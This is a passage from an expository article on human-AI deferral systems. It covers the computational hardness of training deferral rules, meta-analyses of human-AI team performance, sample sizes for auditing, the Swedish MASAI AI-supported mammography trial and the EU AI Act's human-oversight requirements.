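This guarantee assumes that a perfect pair exists and that the features determine exactly when the radiologist errs. The second assumption fails if her mistakes depend on chance or on the patient's records. The guarantee also bounds only the number of readings she must provide. For halfspaces, the algorithm's last step is the exact agreement problem, so saving the radiologist's time doesn't make the computation easier.

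A more direct method is to ask the human about films on which the remaining candidate deferral rules disagree, but this can go on forever when there is more than one perfect pair. In the earlier dataset with three cases, one perfect pair defers (−1, 3) and another defers (3, −1). The human is right on both cases, so her answers can't eliminate either pair, and the method never runs out of cases to ask about.

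### Choosing an answer or combining the evidence

More data don't help if the system can only choose between two incomplete answers. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, illustrate this with two yes/no features and four possible labels. The machine sees only the first feature, such as a summary of the patient's vital signs. The doctor sees only the second, such as what the patient told her. All four combinations are equally likely, and each has its own label:

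| First feature | Second feature | Correct label | Labels the machine can't rule out | Labels the doctor can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 3 | 0, 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0, 2 | 2, 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 |

The machine and the doctor can each narrow the answer to two labels, so each is right half the time. A deferral rule that sees only the first feature can't do better than 50%, whichever cases it hands over. If both guess at random between their two labels, they are both wrong a quarter of the time, so even an oracle that always picked whichever of them was right would reach only 75%. But only one label is on both lists, so a system that combined the two features would always be right.

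Pugnana and colleagues propose training a second predictor that uses both the machine's features and the expert's input, which could be a prediction, a test result or a written note. A selection rule determines when to request that input. If the number of requests is limited, the best rule is to request input when the expected improvement exceeds a threshold determined by the limit. In the example, requesting input for a fifth of patients raises accuracy from 50% to 60%, while deferring a fifth of them to the expert leaves it at 50%.

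A predictor can recover the doctor's feature from her guess, even if she doesn't report the feature and her guess is wrong. This second feature must be 0 if she guesses label 0 or 1, and 1 if she guesses label 2 or 3. Evidence also goes unused when a person hands a decision to a delegate with private features of its own, because only one of them acts. The two could pool their evidence in a conversation, though they can also agree before they have pooled it.

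Hidden information also makes it harder to decide whom to ask. Suppose a group of films look identical to the system, and the classifier is right on 80% of them. Patient records are informative for half the films. The radiologist is right on 95% of those and 55% of the rest. Her average is 75%, so the best deferral rule keeps every film with the classifier, for an accuracy of 80%. A system with access to the records would defer the films with informative records and reach 87.5%. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that a loss of this kind remains whenever the hidden information changes whether the classifier or the expert is more likely to be right.

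Combining a human's prediction with a classifier's risks counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of pneumonia before anyone looks at the X-ray, and a shadow on it raises the probability to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If the radiologist and the classifier both report 80% because of that shadow, the right answer is still 80%. A formula that treats their reports as independent multiplies the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. Nalisnick and colleagues used photographs labelled by people to test a combination method that assumes this independence. The best-calibrated classifier never produced the best combined predictor. Better calibration did improve the combination when a simulated human used only information that the classifier lacked.

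Some of what the human knows may also make no difference to the decision. Suppose a hospital treats every patient whose chance of disease is above 1/6. If the classifier estimates a 60% chance and the radiologist's reading would change this to 40% or 80%, the hospital treats the patient either way. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, prove that a reading has value only if it can change the best action. They estimated this value for five radiologists and five conditions on 500 chest X-rays. In the tenth of cases where the radiologist and the model disagreed most, the reading had no estimated value 11.2% of the time with a treatment threshold of 1/2, and 97.4% of the time with a threshold of 5/6.

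### What experiments with people find

The largest body of evidence on human-AI teams comes from experiments in which people receive AI advice. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. After a small correction for sample size, teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone.

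The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the team fell 0.54 short of it. One of the included papers, by Cabrera and colleagues, ran the same design on different tasks:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

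Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They also cite research on people who follow an AI's suggestions without looking further and people who ignore good suggestions because they dislike automation.

More capable AI has not removed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search for and analyse experiments with generative AI, and found 420 papers by October 2026. Human-AI teams did better than people alone by 0.53. In the much smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, teams did worse than whichever was better, the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. Teams that divided the work into separate parts tended to do better, but these comparisons don't show that the division caused the improvement.

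Individual studies can be too small to settle the question. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation from September 2026, found no significant difference between physicians with AI assistance and the AI alone. The odds ratio was 1.24, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 3.44, so a large difference in either direction remains possible.

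Some of the losses may come from people counting the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models the benefit of advice as the value of its new information minus the harm from using it badly. In this model, a doctor becomes too confident if she treats the AI's advice as independent of her own evidence when the two overlap. With a moderate overlap, advice from a weak AI makes her decisions worse, while advice from a stronger one improves them. With a large overlap, the best arrangement is for either the doctor or the AI to decide alone.

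Another explanation is that the participants had no way to learn when the AI was reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Only ten included conditions in which people found out the correct answers as they went along. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases and no practice. Most of these experiments therefore put people in the situation the no-free-lunch theorem describes, where they had two opinions and no record of when each had been right.

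Among studies that showed people explanations of the AI's advice, teams with feedback did better than the stronger partner by 0.30, although the uncertainty range included zero. Teams without feedback did worse by 0.31. No study varied only the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the results.

Combining answers statistically avoids relying on people to weigh the advice. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025) found that pooled diagnoses from physicians and language models were more accurate than those of either group alone.

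None of these studies traces a team's failure to NP-hardness, and most could not have. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so there was no deferral rule to train. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the human and the AI in advance.

Researchers can detect a computational loss only by comparing a fast training method with an exact search on the same data. On Mozannar and colleagues' noisy synthetic benchmark, which used a simulated human, the best fast method's error was 6.6 percentage points higher than the exact search's. This gap can't be attributed to NP-hardness, because the data weren't built to be hard and a better fast method might close some of it.

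## What follows for the design and oversight of systems that defer to people?

Nobody can promise a hospital the best deferral rule, but the hospital can measure the one it has. It takes a random sample of films with known diagnoses, leaves out any that the developer used for training, runs the system on the rest and counts the mistakes. If the true system error is *p*, the estimate is within two percentage points of it, with 95% confidence, once the number of films *n* satisfies

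$$n \;\ge\; \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{0.02^2}.$$

For an error near 10%, that is 865 films. The right-hand side is largest at *p* = 50%, so 2,401 films are enough for any system, however many features it uses. (The formula relies on a normal approximation. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds exactly, gives 4,612.)

The same films can be used to test many systems. By Hoeffding's inequality, 10,368 films are enough to measure 100 candidate systems at once to within two percentage points, and 21,881 are enough for a million. The number of films needed grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates, but the time needed to try every candidate grows linearly.

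Measuring the error rate for a rare group can require a very large random sample. Suppose 1% of patients have a pacemaker, and the hospital wants to estimate the error rate on their films to within two percentage points. It needs up to 2,401 of those films, so a random sample would have to contain about 240,000 films. If patient records list pacemakers, the hospital can select those films directly. It can't do this for a group that nobody can identify in advance, such as patients whose disease everyone missed.

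A decision can prevent anyone from learning the correct label. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, give the example of online fraud, where a company can discover that a purchase was fraudulent only if it accepted the purchase. An audit that uses only accepted purchases can't measure how many honest customers the system turned away.

### Comparing the team with its members

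A team error of 8% is hard to judge without knowing how the radiologist and the classifier would each do alone. Teams in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues did worse, on average, than the better of the human or the AI alone. Measuring the classifier alone takes no extra work, but to measure the radiologist alone, the radiologist must also read the films that the system would have kept. If the system defers a fifth of 2,401 films, the radiologist must read all 2,401 instead of about 480.

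Using the same films for both measurements makes the comparison more precise. The system and the radiologist give the same answer on every deferred film, so their results can differ only on the films the system keeps. If exactly one of them is right on 10% of films, about 960 films are enough to estimate the difference between their error rates to within two percentage points.

The share of cases that people handle can't replace these baselines. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), language models played a maze game with a human partner. On each turn, the model either moved its own piece or gave the move to the human. Three models that could solve almost every maze alone kept nearly all first moves when the human had no advantage, and gave away about 80% of them when the human's route was shorter. A fourth model, Command R, solved only 22% of mazes alone and gave the human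 60% to 65% of moves whichever piece was closer. Four of the researchers played the human part, so the numbers are only descriptive, but they show that heavy human involvement can result from a weak model rather than a good division of work.

An auditor may also want to know what effect deferral itself has, which *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) treats as a causal question. If the logs contain the classifier's unused predictions on deferred cases, the auditor can compare them with the human's answers on the same cases. If the logs contain only the human's answers, the auditor can compare cases just above the deferral threshold with cases just below it, which should differ in little except who decided them. This second comparison gives the effect only near the threshold. Storing the unused predictions takes few resources, so it seems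 sensible to require it.

### What a developer can be asked for

The table separates requests a developer can meet from one that no developer can meet in general. "Theorem" here includes standard results about sampling.

| Request | Can the developer meet it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Team error on a fresh random sample | Yes, with a few thousand labelled cases | Theorem |
| Human-alone and AI-alone error on the same cases | Yes, with extra human readings | Theorem for the sample size, evidence for the need |
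| Comparison with a plain confidence threshold | Yes | Judgement, based on benchmark evidence |
| Optimality gap for a small linear pair | Yes, though the gap may be wide | Theorem for the bound, evidence for the feasible size |
| Short proof of optimality on every dataset | No, unless NP = coNP | Theorem |

The *optimality gap* in the exact search by Mozannar and colleagues is the difference between the number of errors made by the best pair found so far and the solver's lower bound on the errors of any pair. If, after an hour, the best pair makes 62 errors on 1,000 films and the bound is 55, the pair's training error is at most 0.7 percentage points above the lowest possible within the program's limits on the weights. A good pair can still have a wide gap if the bound is weak. Even with a narrow gap, the pair may be inaccurate on new patients.

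The last row follows from the hardness of exact agreement. One pass through the films is enough to prove that a perfect pair makes no errors. But if the best pair makes even one error, a proof that it is the best must also prove that no perfect pair exists. Deciding whether a perfect pair exists is NP-complete, so if every table without one had a short proof of that fact, NP would equal coNP, the class of yes/no questions for which every "no" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Most researchers think the two classes differ. A purchasing contract that requires a short proof of optimality for any dataset therefore probably can't be met for some datasets, even by a developer with unlimited computing time.

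### Choosing a training method

On real benchmarks, a fixed threshold, a comparison of confidence and joint training had similar accuracy. Their other differences may therefore matter more:

| Method | If the human's accuracy changes | If no human is available |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold on the classifier's confidence | Adjust one number | The classifier has trained on every case |
| Confidence comparison | Retrain the model of the human | The classifier has trained on every case |
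| Joint training | Retrain both parts | The classifier may be weak on deferred cases |

Leitão and colleagues argue that joint training leaves the classifier useless on the cases it usually defers, which makes the system brittle when reviewers are absent. This is fair for losses that ignore the classifier's answers on deferred cases, such as the one from Madras and colleagues. It's too strong for joint training in general, because the 2020 loss from Mozannar and Sontag trains the classifier on every case.

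Suppose a system defers a fifth of films to a radiologist who is right on 90% of them. With joint training, the classifier is right on 97% of the films it keeps and 50% of those it defers. A classifier trained separately is right on 95% and 75%, respectively. While the radiologist is at work, the joint system is 95.6% accurate and the separate one 94.0%. When she is away and the classifier decides everything, accuracy falls to 87.6% for the joint system and 91.0% for the separate one. Joint training therefore gives higher overall accuracy unless she is away more than 32% of the time. A hospital can also keep a second classifier, trained on all films, for her absences.

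Leitão and colleagues note that fraud analysts look at the model's score when they review a purchase, and that the score doesn't help them if the model never learned to classify the difficult purchases. If the same model has to both route cases and help people decide the deferred ones, separate training looks safer.

Once a deferral system is in use, the data for retraining it is incomplete, because people see only the cases it defers. Leitão and colleagues point out that the cases it keeps have no human prediction and differ systematically from the deferred ones, so the system can't learn from its own records how people would do on the cases it keeps. Filling in the missing predictions with a model of the human doesn't solve this, because that model has learned from a biased selection of cases.

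One remedy is to send people a small random share of the cases the system keeps. If a hospital's system keeps 80,000 films a year and sends the radiologist 2% of them, she reads an extra 1,600. With true diagnoses for those films, the hospital can estimate a 5% error rate on kept films to within about 1.1 percentage points, and it gains unbiased data for retraining. Detecting a change in the radiologist's accuracy takes a similar number of readings. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 90% to 85%, at the usual 5% significance level, the hospital needs about 680 labelled readings from before the change and 680 from after it.

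Requiring interpretable rules can make a system harder to optimise. Mozannar and colleagues use halfspaces, which are linear rules, partly because people can see how much weight each feature has, but the hardness theorem depends on the restriction to halfspaces. A regulator who insists on linear rules can't also insist on the best ones for large problems. A linear rule is easy to optimise and read when it has two or three features, but not when it has 2,000 image features.

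### One radiologist or two

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. A Swedish trial called MASAI used AI to decide which scans needed the second reader. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, describe the procedure:

1. Software called Transpara gives each scan a risk score from 1 to 10.
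2. Scans with scores of 1 to 9 go to one radiologist, who must have more than two years' experience in breast imaging. Scans with a score of 10 go to two.
3. The radiologists see the score from the start. On scans that score 8 or more, they can then turn on marks that highlight suspicious areas.
4. They decide whether to recall the woman for more tests, and can take difficult scans to a meeting of two radiologists. For the 1% of scans with the highest risk, their instructions are to recall the woman unless the finding is an obvious false alarm.

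The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to standard double reading. The workload and detection figures below come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, and the last three rows from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*:

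| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers diagnosed after a clear screening, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

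The number of readings fell by 44.2%, almost entirely because of the routing rule. Only 3,800 scans, or 7.2%, scored 10. The trial mainly aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20% in cancers found between screenings, and it did. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so there may be no real reduction.

This design is more cautious than the deferral systems in the theorems because the AI never decides a scan alone. The radiologists often disagreed with it, recalling only 38.9% of the women whose scans were in the highest-risk group. The software failed on 342 scans, which two radiologists read as usual.

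The routing rule was also computationally trivial. Once scored, *N* scans allow at most *N* + 1 different thresholds, and a computer could compare them all if it knew what one reader and two readers would have decided on each scan. The trial tested only one threshold, so it provides no evidence that a score of 10 is the best place to add the second reader. It also doesn't show that routing led to the extra cancer detections, because readers in the AI group also saw risk scores and marks on the images. Hernström and colleagues showed the scores so that readers would be more alert on high-risk scans and less inclined to raise false alarms on low-risk ones.

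Overall system error would have been a useless measure here. Only about 8 in 1,000 women in the AI group were diagnosed with cancer, so a system that cleared everyone would have an error of 0.8%. Sensitivity is the important measure, but it is estimated only from the small number of women with cancer. Even with 53,043 women in the group, the confidence interval for sensitivity extends about four percentage points either side of the estimate. Narrowing that to two points would take about 1,500 cancers, which means screening about 190,000 women and then waiting two years for the missed cancers to appear.

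The uncertainty is even greater for particular groups. Radiologists with AI found 31 invasive lobular cancers, a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram, compared with 40 under double reading. The ratio of the two rates could plausibly be anywhere from 0.48 to 1.23. Among women with extremely dense breasts, Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported a sensitivity of 71.1% with AI and 60% without, so screening with AI still missed more than a quarter of cancers.

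AI-supported screening found 20% more cancers than double reading among the first 80,000 women in the trial and 29% more in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the increase grew because radiologists learned to use the AI and came to trust it more. The difference could also be due to chance, since the confidence intervals overlap heavily.

Lång and colleagues decided in advance that AI-supported screening would fail their safety test if it had found 3 or fewer cancers per 1,000 women by the interim check, and it found 6.1. Other organisations could set a similar limit before they let a system route cases, because it's easier to agree on what result is unacceptable before anyone has seen the data.

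### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include some medical devices and systems for hiring or credit scoring. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. The required level of oversight depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

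These rules don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their start date to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices that need outside certification. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where product law already gives equal protection, and it can then limit some of the Act's requirements for those products, including the ones on oversight.

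Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A provider that retrains a deferral rule would have to judge whether this is a significant change, so the exemption could discourage some providers from updating a rule after the human's behaviour changes.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act has no general rule about which cases should go to a person, and it sets no target for the accuracy of the human and the AI together. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy only for the AI system. The closest thing to a routing rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

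This leaves a gap for systems that defer. A radiologist can reverse the AI's output only on films she sees, and the deferral rule determines which films those are. If the rule leaves the wrong films to the AI, she can't prevent the errors on them, however well she reviews the rest. One could argue that oversight is "effective" only if somebody also checks a sample of the films left to the AI, but that is an interpretation the article doesn't state.

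Technical standards could fill the gap. A system that meets the EU's official standards counts as complying with the matching parts of the AI Act. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, only one such standard had appeared, on quality management, and the others were still in development. A standard on oversight could reasonably require figures for the error on kept cases, the error on deferred cases and the two baselines, which are all measurable, but it shouldn't require proof that the routing is optimal.

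### Should worst-case theorems guide policy?

One can object that none of this requires a hardness theorem. The Swedish trial went well without anyone solving a computationally hard problem. The difficult tables come from graph puzzles, and hospital records are unlikely to resemble them. Some methods are also slow in theory but fast in practice. The simplex method for linear programming takes exponential time on some specially constructed inputs, yet companies use it every day, and nobody would regulate airline scheduling on the basis of those inputs.

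The theorem concerns how far a system falls short of the best pair of classifier and deferral rule. It doesn't give the probability that training will fail on real medical images, and it doesn't justify banning deferral or sending every case to a person. If a hospital needs an error below 4% and has measured 3%, it can use the system safely even if an undiscovered pair would achieve 2%, because the gap is a missed improvement and adds no hidden risk.

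Policy often relies on guarantees, which must hold in the worst case. A vendor who claims that its training method always finds the best division of work is making a claim about every dataset. The theorem shows that no fast method for training pairs of halfspaces can meet that standard unless NP = RP. This is a reason to judge a system by its measured performance instead of its algorithm's reputation.

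Training can also fall short on data that nobody designed to be difficult, as most of the methods did on Mozannar and colleagues' realizable synthetic data. A hospital that had tried only one of those methods would have seen no sign that a much better solution existed, and might have concluded that combining its radiologist and classifier had little benefit. A disappointing result from one training method is weak evidence against deferral. Before giving up, the hospital should try a second method or, if the problem is small enough, an exact search.
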